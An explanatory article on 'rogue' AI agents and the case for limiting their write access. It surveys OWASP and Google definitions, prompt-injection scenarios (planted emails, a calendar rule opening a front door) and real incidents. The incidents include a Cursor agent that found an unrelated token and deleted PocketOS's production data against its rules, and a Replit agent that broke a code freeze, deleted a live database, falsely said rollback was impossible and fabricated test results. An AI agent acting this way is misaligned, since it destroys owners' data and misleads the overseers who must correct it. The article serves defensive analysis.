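# Rogue agents in multi-agent software and the case for restricting their write access

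## Agents, shared state and write access

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it act on other systems as well as produce text. Companies now run many agents at once on the same databases, code repositories and files. When an agent acts outside what its operators authorised and does serious damage, people in the industry tend to call it a rogue agent. They use the term in several senses and for quite different events. An agent may delete the wrong records by mistake, follow instructions that an attacker planted, choose a forbidden way to finish its task, or overwrite another agent's work even though neither has malfunctioned.

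One remedy for all of these cases is to restrict write access, which is an agent's permission to change things. Whatever goes wrong inside an agent, it can do damage only through systems it can alter. Stein (2026) argues in *How are AI agents used?* that the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, but the tools available to it determine whether that tendency becomes a harmful action. An agent with only reasoning tools can still deceive its users, but it cannot delete their data.

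### Agents and systems of agents

A person gives the model a task and a list of tools with a description of each. The model produces text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as to run a search, open a file or send a message. An ordinary program around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then runs again on the longer text. This loop repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the program hits a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

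Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance, from agents, in which the model chooses the next step. This makes agents useful for jobs whose steps nobody can predict, but it also means that nobody can list beforehand everything an agent will do.

Engineers call the program surrounding a model scaffolding. The US standards agency NIST uses the term in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which says an agent system consists of at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools for a range of discretionary actions. To use a database, the model must produce a request for the scaffolding to act on, so an operator can add a security check before the scaffolding acts.

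A multi-agent system is software in which several agents work at once on systems they share. In one common design, an agent called the orchestrator splits a job among worker agents and combines their results. The developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's description of its research tool, in which one agent plans an investigation and creates others to search in parallel. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes the same arrangement in coding, with a lead agent delegating to teammates that research, debug and build in parallel. Each agent can have its own model, tools, permissions and memory, as the law firm Reed Smith notes in its summary of guidance that six cybersecurity agencies from five countries issued in May 2026. A worker may therefore be able to do things that its orchestrator cannot.

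Those descriptions all assume that somebody designed the group, but agents can also end up working on the same data without any design. For example, two developers may each start a coding agent on the same repository, or a company may buy a billing agent from one vendor and a support agent from another, both of which edit the customer records. These groups have no orchestrator, and the agents may have no sign of each other. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) defines multi-agent systems by delegated authority over tools, shared persistent memory and messages between agents. Agents in an accidental group may exchange no messages and still do damage through the data they share, so it makes sense to count the group as a multi-agent system too.

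### Shared state, and what counts as a write

State is the programmer's word for whatever a system stores and will find again later. It is shared state when more than one agent or person reads it or relies on it. The usual kinds are these:

| Kind of shared state | What it holds | Example of a write |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Records such as customers, orders and balances | Changing the delivery address on an order |
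| Code repository | A program's source code and the history of changes to it | Merging a change into the version that the next release will use |
| Memory store | Notes that agents keep from one task to the next | Saving a note that a customer wants invoices by post |
| Message queue | Jobs and messages waiting for some program to pick them up | Adding a job to refund an order |
| Package cache | Local copies of software libraries, which save repeated downloads | Replacing the stored copy of a library with a newer version |
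| Public web page | Text that anyone may read, including other companies' agents | Editing an encyclopedia article |

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents whose behaviour depends on state stored from earlier sessions, and it counts task ledgers, permissions and credentials as part of that state. If permissions are stored as data, an agent that can edit them can widen its own write access.

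Ding and colleagues contrast agents that keep state between tasks with the older kind that starts each task afresh. An error in an agent's working text disappears when the agent resets, unless the agent has saved it. For example, a false note that one agent puts in a memory store in March can influence a different agent in June, and correcting the June agent's instructions will not remove the note.

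Write access is permission to create, change or delete shared state, or to cause an effect outside the system, such as a payment or an email. Reading leaves shared state unchanged. Deleting is a write because the next reader finds something different, and overwriting a record also deletes its old value. Outside effects belong in the same category because they too change the world beyond the agent, and often no one has an earlier copy to restore. NIST makes nearly the same distinction in its notice, which is about agents that can affect "external state", meaning persistent changes outside the agent system.

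A single instruction often mixes all of these. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a request to schedule follow-up emails, which sets off five tools. One fills in a template, one reads from a customer database of 50,000 records, one calls an outside service that rates email senders, one puts a message on a queue and one adds an entry to an audit log. The last two are writes, and the emails are outside effects once sent, though the person who typed the request may have thought only of the emails.

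Reading and writing can be hard to separate. Some reads also cause a write. An agent that fetches a library through a shared cache has asked only to read, but the cache may keep a copy and serve it to the next agent. General-purpose tools are a larger difficulty. Stein distinguishes narrow tools, such as one that only sends cryptocurrency, from tools that open an unconstrained environment, such as control of a web browser or a whole computer. An operator can tell whether a narrow tool writes, but a tool that runs any command can read, write and delete whatever the machine can reach, so an agent given that tool gets all of those permissions.

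### Credentials, scopes and sandboxes

Systems that hold anything valuable require a program to present a credential before they give it access. The credential may be a password, a cryptographic key, or a token, which is a string of characters that the program sends with its requests. The receiving system checks the token but often cannot tell which agent sent it or for what purpose.

A token's scope is the set of operations and data it gives access to, sometimes with an expiry date. A narrowly scoped token might let an agent read one repository until Friday, while a broad one might let it change or delete every repository the company owns. Ding and colleagues also use "scope" for stored items, to mean which user, task, tool or group may use an item and for how long. They point out that a cached credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to expire.

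Access tokens can also pass from one agent to another. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a set of slides for the software-security project OWASP, gives the example of a coding assistant with a powerful token for the code-hosting site GitHub. During a hand-off, the token reaches a second agent that should have had fewer privileges. The second agent can now make a private repository public or delete it, though nobody decided to allow this. A list of the permissions each agent received at the start may therefore understate what each can do later.

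Scopes restrict what other systems will accept from an agent, and a sandbox can also restrict what the agent can reach. A sandbox is a closed-off environment, typically a virtual machine or a container with its own files and little or no network access, in which the agent's commands run. If an agent wipes the disk in a good sandbox, only a copy is lost. However, a sandbox does not protect the systems it lets the agent reach. If it allows traffic to a company's production database (the live one, on which customers depend) and holds a token that can write there, the agent can still damage that database. Sotiropoulos therefore recommends using strict tool scopes and sandboxes together, and NIST observes that some organisations already build agent systems on the principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the permissions its task needs.

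### Prompt injection and threat models

Prompt injection means placing text in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is handling as a single sequence of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which is which.

Whether a limit on write access is sensible depends on the threat model, which is what security engineers call a description of what needs protecting, what is expected to cause harm, and which parts of the system are assumed to be trustworthy. For example, a shop might have an agent that answers customers' emails and can issue refunds. The owner wants to protect the order records and the money. The agent might misread the refund policy, or a customer might plant an instruction in an email. The owner trusts the database software,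 the payment provider and the staff.

People disagree about whether to trust the model itself. An owner who distrusts only the incoming email may be content to screen it, but one who also distrusts the model will want a cap on refunds stored where the agent cannot change it.

NIST describes what to protect in the traditional computer security terms of confidentiality (only the right people see the data), integrity (the data stay correct) and availability (the data and services are there when someone needs them). Limits on writing mostly protect integrity and availability. They help with confidentiality only when a leak requires the agent to send something out or post it where others can see it.

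The causes NIST lists are hostile data that a model meets in training or in use, backdoors deliberately built into a model, and models that do harm although nobody has tampered with them. Its examples of the last cause include misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. A collision between two agents that are each working properly does not fit any of these descriptions well. NIST asks separately about threats specific to multi-agent systems.

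### How agents came to hold write access

Programming is probably much of the reason agents have write access. It was the first large use of agents, and a coding assistant is of little use if it cannot save files. Stein examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard from late 2024 for connecting agents to outside systems. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Stein classed each tool as one for perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) or action (modifying something outside the agent). Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, mainly because developers took up general-purpose tools for operating a browser or a computer. Downloads may reflect what developers were trying out more than what companies run every day. Anthropic, in an analysis of coding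 sessions up to April 2026, reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

Agents are now used beyond programming. In 2026, NIST described agents that operate autonomously for hours, manage email and calendars, and shop for goods. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, described agentic systems as increasingly part of "mission-critical environments". *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported in October on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent change a production environment without anyone checking its work.

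Few of these organisations seem to have decided, permission by permission, what their agents should be able to change. In Zorz's account, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a study by the software firm Syskit in which only 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a quarter of companies run agents on APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another, and that four in ten have not worked out how those agents log in. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that permissions stay loose because it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt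 the workflow that made it useful. Companies plan to tighten the permissions once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes." Illumio has an interest in saying so, and surveys of this kind often come from firms with something to sell. The explanation is still plausible, since a permission that is too narrow stops work at once, while one that is too broad causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

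Enterprises may be growing more cautious about letting agents change production systems. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports an August survey of 140 readers and panel members of the technology site VentureBeat. Of these, 27% already let some low-risk agents deploy changes without human validation. Among organisations that use autonomous agents, the share that either allowed such changes or was building towards them within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, while the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. Respondents were self-selected and were not the same people in both months, so a swing that size in four weeks is partly suspect. But the share allowing or building towards unvalidated changes also fell among respondents with the final say over AI purchases, from 88%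 to 61%.

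## What people mean by a rogue agent

When people worry about letting agents change production systems, they often talk about an agent "going rogue". Security organisations, researchers and journalists all use the word, but they would disagree about which of these three invented agents deserve it:

- A manager asks an agent to delete some old test data. The agent mistakes the live customer table for the test copy and deletes it.
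- An agent that handles invoices reads an email in which an attacker has planted an instruction to change a supplier's bank details. The agent changes them.
- A developer asks an agent to release a software fix by the evening, but forbids it to release anything that a colleague has not approved. No colleague is free. The agent mentions the rule in its working text and releases the fix anyway.

### OWASP's entry on rogue agents

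OWASP, which is led by a non-profit foundation, publishes top-ten lists of risks that companies commonly use as a baseline for their security programmes. In December 2025 it released the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (OWASP, 2025), whose last entry, ASI10, is "Rogue Agents".

OWASP defines rogue agents as "malicious or compromised AI agents that deviate from their intended function or authorized scope", as quoted in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author sat on the review board for OWASP's list. These agents act "harmfully, deceptively, or parasitically" towards other agents or people.

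The entry covers what an agent does after it begins to deviate, while other entries cover the initial intrusion. According to *OWASP ASI10*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, an injected prompt or a tampered component can start the deviation, but the agent's later behaviour is what makes it rogue. Snyk's *Rogue agents* and SecureFlag's *Rogue Agents Vulnerability in LLM*, both from security-training providers, give the same account.

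A longer version of the invoice case shows where the neighbouring entries apply. The planted email redirecting the agent is goal hijack (ASI01). If the agent also saves a note that the new bank details are verified, and the note misleads it next month, that is memory and context poisoning (ASI06). If a payments agent and an accounting agent both rely on the note and pass the error on, that is a cascading failure (ASI08), which OWASP defines as a single fault spreading across agents and compounding. The agent becomes rogue (ASI10) if it keeps changing suppliers' details after staff delete the email. PointGuard AI gives a similar example of an agent that keeps leaking data after its operators remove the poisoned source.

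Removing the planted text may be enough to end a goal hijack, but with a rogue agent the operator has to stop the agent itself, for instance by revoking its credentials.

In practice, the entries on OWASP's list overlap heavily. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 publicly reported AI failures, attacks and demonstrated vulnerabilities, of which 451 fell within the list's scope. It assigned those 451 records a total of 964 OWASP codes, and 350 of the records received more than one.

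Snyk illustrates drift with an invented agent called Indexer, which reads documents from approved repositories and updates a company's search index. It reads a planted page, written like an ordinary internal memo, that recommends broader coverage and calls popularity the best sign of a document's value. Indexer starts following links out of the approved repositories and ranking rarely opened documents lower. Security advisories drop out of the search results, and a compliance review misses a known vulnerability. This happens without any deletions by Indexer or changes to its permissions.

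Snyk concludes that rogue agents emerge when behaviour breaks down, "not when access controls fail". If that were generally true, restricting permissions would do little to stop them. But Indexer could read the company's wider document store even though its job required only the approved repositories, so a narrower permission would have prevented the first step. Bad rankings are harder to prevent, because Indexer's job is to write scores to the index and an ordinary permission cannot separate good scores from bad ones.

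It is also unclear whether a rogue agent has to be malicious. Resilient Cyber quotes a definition that uses the phrase "malicious or compromised". Sotiropoulos, who chaired the work on the list, uses both "malicious" and "misaligned" in one set of slides. Microsoft, whose staff helped review the list, describes agents "drifting or being compromised" in *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. An agent can drift without any hostile aim, so Microsoft's wording covers many more agents. The glossary entry *Rogue Agent (ASI10)*, from the industry group NHIMG, excludes simple misconfigurations and noisy failures of automation.

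### Google's rogue actions

Google's *Focus on Agents*, part of its framework for securing AI, defines rogue actions as "Unintended actions executed by a model-based agent, whether accidental or malicious". Because the term applies to actions rather than agents, a normally reliable agent can commit a single rogue action.

Accidental rogue actions come from errors in planning, reasoning or interpreting the surroundings. For example, a user asks an agent to email Mike, and it emails the wrong Mike and shares private information. Google remarks that people sometimes call this risk misalignment, which is a much looser use of the term than usual. Malicious rogue actions come from an attacker who manipulates the model, for example through prompt injection. They may happen long after the attack. Google describes a rule hidden in a calendar invitation that later causes an agent to open the user's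 front door during an unrelated task.

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) defines the term slightly more widely, as "unintended, harmful, or policy-violating" behaviour. It adds that the potential impact of a rogue action grows directly with the agent's permissions. This is true of both accidents and attacks, which is probably the best reason for Google to put them in one category.

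### Agents that falter or drift

Some researchers call an agent rogue when it is only confused. Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, studied groups of agents that share information to solve a puzzle or manage a common resource. In these groups, one uncertain agent can mislead the others or act too soon and make the whole group fail. They define a rogue agent by its effect on the group's task, even if no one has attacked it and it has no aim of its own.

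*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a paper on the agent software OpenClaw, uses "rogue agent" for one that gradually departs from what its user wanted, even if no outsider has interfered. One common cause is a lost instruction. During a long task, an agent accumulates more text than its model can take in, so the software around it compresses the earlier part and can drop a rule the user gave at the start. The agent may still produce coherent text, which makes the loss hard to notice. Later steps then build on the first wrong assumption, so a small mistake leads to others.

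The OpenClaw paper describes rogue behaviour as an internal loss of control. This is close to the drift in OWASP's entry, but OWASP's definition begins with malicious or compromised agents.

### Films and the press

People used the word "rogue" for animals and other people before they applied it to software. A rogue elephant is one that lives apart from the herd and is dangerous, and a rogue trader is an employee who makes trades beyond the limits set by their employer. In science fiction and in writing about catastrophic risk, a rogue AI is usually one that people can no longer control. HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Skynet in the *Terminator* films are famous examples.

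Security specialists mostly use the term in a sense closer to "rogue trader". Sotiropoulos describes rogue agents as "autonomous insider threats", and he gave one slide on deceptive behaviour the heading "not a Terminator Movie". OWASP's entry still contains some of the older sense. PointGuard AI lists among its scenarios agents that create unauthorised copies of themselves, which would be hard to shut down.

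The press uses the term more loosely. Entrepreneur's *Your AI Agents Can Go Rogue Without You Knowing* says that people often use "rogue AI" for systems that depart from their established behaviour or give unpredictable results, and that such systems may have no malicious intent. By contrast, TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes ASI10 as compromised or misaligned agents that "act maliciously while appearing legitimate". SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*, produced in partnership with OWASP, also stresses deception. A headline about a rogue agent therefore gives little idea of whether the agent misread a table name or concealed what it was doing.

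### The definitions applied to the three cases

The table shows how each definition would classify the three agents. Some of the classifications are matters of judgement, because none of the definitions was written for these cases.

| Definition | Deletes the wrong table | Obeys a planted instruction | Knowingly breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's ASI10 | No; this is tool misuse (ASI02) | Not at first; yes if it carries on after the planted text is gone | Yes if "misaligned" is enough; doubtful if the agent must be "malicious or compromised" |
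| Google's rogue actions | Yes, accidental | Yes, malicious | Yes, as a breach of policy |
| Barbi and colleagues | Yes, if the group's task fails | Yes, if the group's task fails | No, if the task succeeds |
| *Security of OpenClaw Agents* | No, if it is a single error | Unclear; the emphasis is on internal causes | Yes, if it is part of a drift from what the user wanted |
| Loose press use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
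| AI beyond human control | No | No | No, while someone can still stop it |

OWASP has a separate entry for an agent that stays within its privileges but uses a legitimate tool unsafely, and one of its examples is deleting valuable data. An agent that deletes the wrong customer table while acting within its privileges belongs there, even though this is the sort of damage people fear from a rogue agent. The boundary is not firm, however. In their launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario associate rogue agents with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", and their example is an agent on the coding platform Replit that deleted a live database.

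An agent that knowingly breaks a rule fits these definitions worst. Nobody has compromised it, and it is trying to do what the developer asked, so it is hard to call it malicious. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* attributes accidental rogue actions to hallucination or reasoning errors and malicious ones to prompt injection, and neither describes an agent that knows the rule and breaks it anyway. Barbi and colleagues measure whether the group completes its task, and the fix does go out on time. Still, OWASP's entry is probably meant to include such agents. In one of PointGuard AI's scenarios, an agent told to cut costs deletes the company's backups because that saves the most money.

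It is also difficult to establish that the agent acted knowingly. If the software had lost the rule about approval when it compressed the agent's earlier text, the agent would have released the same fix at the same moment, but by mistake. An investigator who sees only the release cannot tell whether the agent knew it was breaking the rule. A record of the text the model received would help, and so would the model's working text, although that is not always a reliable account of why a model acted.

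### Four causes

The most useful definition of "rogue" for deciding an agent's write access covers any agent acting outside what its operators authorised, whatever the cause. If an agent deletes a company's customer table, the company loses the same data whether the agent misread the table's name or followed an attacker's instruction. The cause still matters for prevention, because screening incoming email may stop some planted instructions but will not stop an agent from confusing two tables.

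The security company Trend Micro made an early division by cause in 2024. It separated malicious rogues, which attackers install on other people's systems, from accidental ones, which result from human error or the limits of the technology, and from subverted ones, which attackers turn to their own purposes. The first group lies outside the present question, because the attacker is the operator and the AI does what it was built to do. The accidental group is too broad, since it would have to hold both the agent that misread a name and the agent that disregarded a rule. Four causes cover the ground better:

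- Mistake: the agent pursues its assigned task but does harm through an error or a false belief.
- Hijack: the agent follows an attacker's instructions, using the permissions its operator gave it.
- Self-chosen course: with no attacker involved, the agent pursues an aim, or uses a means, that its operators did not want.
- Clash: two or more agents each do their own job properly, but their changes to shared data conflict.

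The causes can combine. An agent might delete a table by mistake and then choose to hide the deletion, or a planted instruction might lead it to overwrite another agent's work.

A definition of "rogue agent" that required an attacker would exclude much of the recorded harm. Kumar and colleagues list 81 cases in which a generative AI agent acted and a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. By their count, 44 were attacks or attempted attacks observed in the wild, and 34 were failures with no adversary. The list includes only cases that became public, so it does not measure how often agents fail, and the researchers' employer sells agent-security products. The registry also uses a single category for agents that act without an adversary's prompting, so it does not separate mistakes from actions the agent chose.

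Clashes are the hardest of the four to fit under existing definitions. Suppose a shop has ten lamps in stock, and a sales agent and a deliveries agent both read that number. The sales agent sells three and writes seven. The deliveries agent receives five and writes fifteen, which erases the sale, so the record shows fifteen lamps when the shop has twelve. Snyk contrasts cascading failures, in which agents correctly process bad data, with rogue behaviour, in which an agent correctly carries out a changed interpretation of its task. Here both agents read accurate data, and neither changed its interpretation. The word "rogue" doesn't fit either agent well, but nobody authorised the result, and it could happen only because both agents had permission to write to the same record.

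## First view: the agent made a mistake

Many people who run software for a living find stories about rogue agents familiar. They think that most of these agents were trying to do their jobs and did them badly, and that the damage was large only because somebody had given the agents permissions they should never have had. Reliability engineers already plan for employees who type commands into the wrong window and for buggy scripts. They assume errors will happen and try to limit how much any one error can destroy.

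Priebe's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* (2026), published by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, states this view bluntly and compares the agent to a contractor who takes a foolish shortcut on a Friday afternoon. SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) goes further, claiming that in four incidents, including one in which researchers tricked an agent into leaking data, each agent did what it was built to do while everything around it failed. That claim is too broad, because nobody builds a coding agent to delete its owner's database.

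This view holds that the cause was an honest error and that the agent's permissions were too broad. Public incidents give good evidence that permissions were too broad, but much patchier evidence that the cause was an honest error.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, had a coding agent working on a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the software where mistakes are supposed to be harmless. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes what happened next.

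The agent ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from its hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked for a deletion. The agent needed a token to carry it out, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for every other operation too, including deleting storage. The agent sent a single request. Nine seconds later the volume was gone, along with the production database and the backups that Railway kept on it.

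The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup.

The deletion took place on Friday 24 April, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, implies that it was Saturday, but that is when Crane published his account, and he wrote of "yesterday afternoon". The 30-hour outage that many reports mention is the time between the deletion and Crane's post. By then his customers were working again on the old backup, with large gaps in their data, so the total outage was probably shorter than 30 hours and the gaps lasted longer.

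Early reports also overstated the permanent loss. Crane wrote that three months of reservations were gone, from what he could see at the time. By Monday 27 April he had announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes it as apparently complete. Some catalogues still repeat the early account. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, records "significant data loss".

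Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token had full powers. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway had not made the option obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work needed.

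Both may be partly right. As Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens limit where they work, and only the logins meant for outside apps have finer permissions. PocketOS presumably needed its token to manage the domains of its live service, so a token limited to that project might still have been able to delete the project's storage. The job required a token that could only change domains.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the backups. Crane cited a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and argued that a copy stored beside the original hardly counts as a backup. Railway answered that it also keeps disaster backups at another site for every customer, and that the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane could not have known this on the Saturday, because Railway had not yet been able to tell him whether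 recovery was possible.

Crane complained that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands and that they did not stop this one. He added that a Cursor employee had admitted in December 2025 to a critical bug in the product's read-only planning mode, after an agent deleted files despite an order to halt. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic after the recovery, so the public account of Cursor's part in the deletion comes almost entirely from Crane, an angry customer.

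The agent could not have done this damage without permission to delete production storage. It also mattered that the deletion took effect at once. A person who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but a program using the older interface had no such delay until Railway added one that week. Railway's system checked the token and found it valid, so Priebe is wrong to call the fatal request "unauthenticated". The error matters because the access check worked as designed, and that design let a token for managing domains destroy a database.

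When critics told Crane that he had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to the Australian magazine Information Age. His answer is a problem for the view that this was only a mistake. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, it had a false belief, although an agent's explanation after the event is poor evidence of why it acted. But looking for another credential was not a wrong guess about what the deletion would affect, and neither was breaking a written rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested, which the agent did when it deleted the data.

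Withholding a token from an agent therefore achieves little if the agent can read a file containing a more powerful one. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* recommends assuming that an agent will find every credential in a company's code. It is based on an interview in which Crane showed the rules file and the token on camera. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, but the advice follows from the incident alone.

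### The Replit deletion

Nine months earlier, an agent had deleted a live database without needing to find a credential. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out Replit, a platform where an agent builds apps from descriptions in ordinary language. The agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune reported. The AI Incident Database dates the event to 18 July 2025.

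Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. Software teams can enforce a freeze by switching off everyone's permission to release changes, but Lemkin could only type the rule into the conversation, and the agent kept its permissions. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters and said that Replit's architecture made a real freeze impossible to enforce. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands against live business data after database queries came back empty.

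The agent could do this because it had write access to the production database while doing development work. SaaStr admitted some fault. It had never occurred to the company that the same database would be used for trying out changes and for the preview of the app. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically, and according to Fortune it also started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change the live code.

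The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, would not work. Lemkin then got the data back and posted that the rollback did work, in a message that LatestLY reproduces. Masad, quoted by The Stack, said that Replit had backups and a one-click restore. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost data that was still in storage.

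People classify this case differently. Sotiropoulos and colleagues used it as their example of a rogue agent when they launched OWASP's list, and the agent also reportedly fabricated test results and data, according to the AI Incident Database. An engineer who sees the case as a mistake would answer that an unreliable program had write access to the only copy of the database in use, and that separating the two databases would have saved the records whatever the agent did. That is correct about the records, but it doesn't explain the fabricated test results.

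### Lost files and a lost television season

A case from September 2026 is a much purer example of a mistake. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data. It completed most of its tasks. One task was to rebuild a testing environment that contained junctions, which are Windows entries that look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes.

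Nothing in this description of the incident suggests that the agent broke a rule, took a credential or misled anybody. It was wrong about what was in a folder. It could do the damage only because it had permission to delete the live files during a job that concerned only the test copy. An instruction to delete only inside the test folder would probably not have helped, because as far as the agent could tell, it was inside that folder. The agent needed to run under an account that could not delete the live files.

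The agent also damaged the project's code repository, and the owner could not recover its history because there was no copy on another machine. Programmers on Reddit blamed the owner for not keeping one. The criticism was partly fair, but a remote copy would have reduced the loss without preventing the deletion.

The evidence is thinner for an incident in Swedish television. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relays a story from the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted a finished season of the competition show *The Challenge*. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to edit the whole season again from the surviving raw footage. TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor" and not to AI.

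TV4's finding and the newspaper's story can both be true, since a person must have given the agent its access. That access had to include permission to delete finished edits. Nobody has said publicly what the agent was doing on the server, so outsiders can't tell whether it needed that permission for its work or just inherited it.

### Amazon and the Kiro outage

Amazon has argued the case about permissions more forcefully than anyone, in its own defence. Early in 2026 the Financial Times reported on a mid-December 2025 interruption at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to GeekWire's summary, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to an AWS system. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

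Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), and that the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. The statement does not dispute that Kiro deleted the environment.

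The Financial Times's *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* quotes Amazon's explanation that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". The important permission was the right to delete a production environment without anyone else's agreement. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the tools had an operator's level of access and that AWS did not require peer review at the time. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production.

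Amazon also said it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but in this case an agent did. The broad role explains why the deletion could happen and why nobody stopped it, but not why Kiro chose to delete a working environment, which an experienced engineer with the same role might rarely or never do. To call the agent's involvement a coincidence, Amazon would need to show that people with such roles make this error about as often as agents do, and it has published no such figures. It also sells agents to its cloud customers, so it has a reason to prefer the explanation about access.

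The newspaper's sources also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim of a second event at AWS entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place in another part of Amazon, which suggests the dispute was over where it happened.

Restricting an agent's write access would not have prevented the mistake in a different Amazon incident. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail site had four severe failures in one week in March 2026, including one that locked shoppers out of the checkout for six hours. Amazon said that AI tools were involved in only one of the four, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The agent needed only to read the wiki, and the engineer had the write access. An internal document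 originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer run of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting the document was written for.

### Cyera's collection of cases

Single incidents can't establish that most rogue agents were merely mistaken. The largest attempt to count incidents is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data-security company Cyera. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, using the AI Incident Database, the OECD's trackers, safety research, the security press and engineers' online discussions. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select the relevant ones and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. They considered 344 of the resulting cases verified and relevant to businesses. In 188 of those, an AI system directly harmed an organisation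 without the involvement of an outside attacker.

They sorted the cases by the harm done. The last column below is inferred from their examples because they did not record permissions for each case.

| Kind of harm | Cases | Example | Access the damage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak access control, bypassed guardrails or widened privileges | 59 | An agent told to close one cryptocurrency position moved nearly all of the user's available balance to another account | Moving funds between accounts |
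| Exposed data or secrets | 22 | A coding agent displayed secret keys despite a prohibition | Reading the keys |
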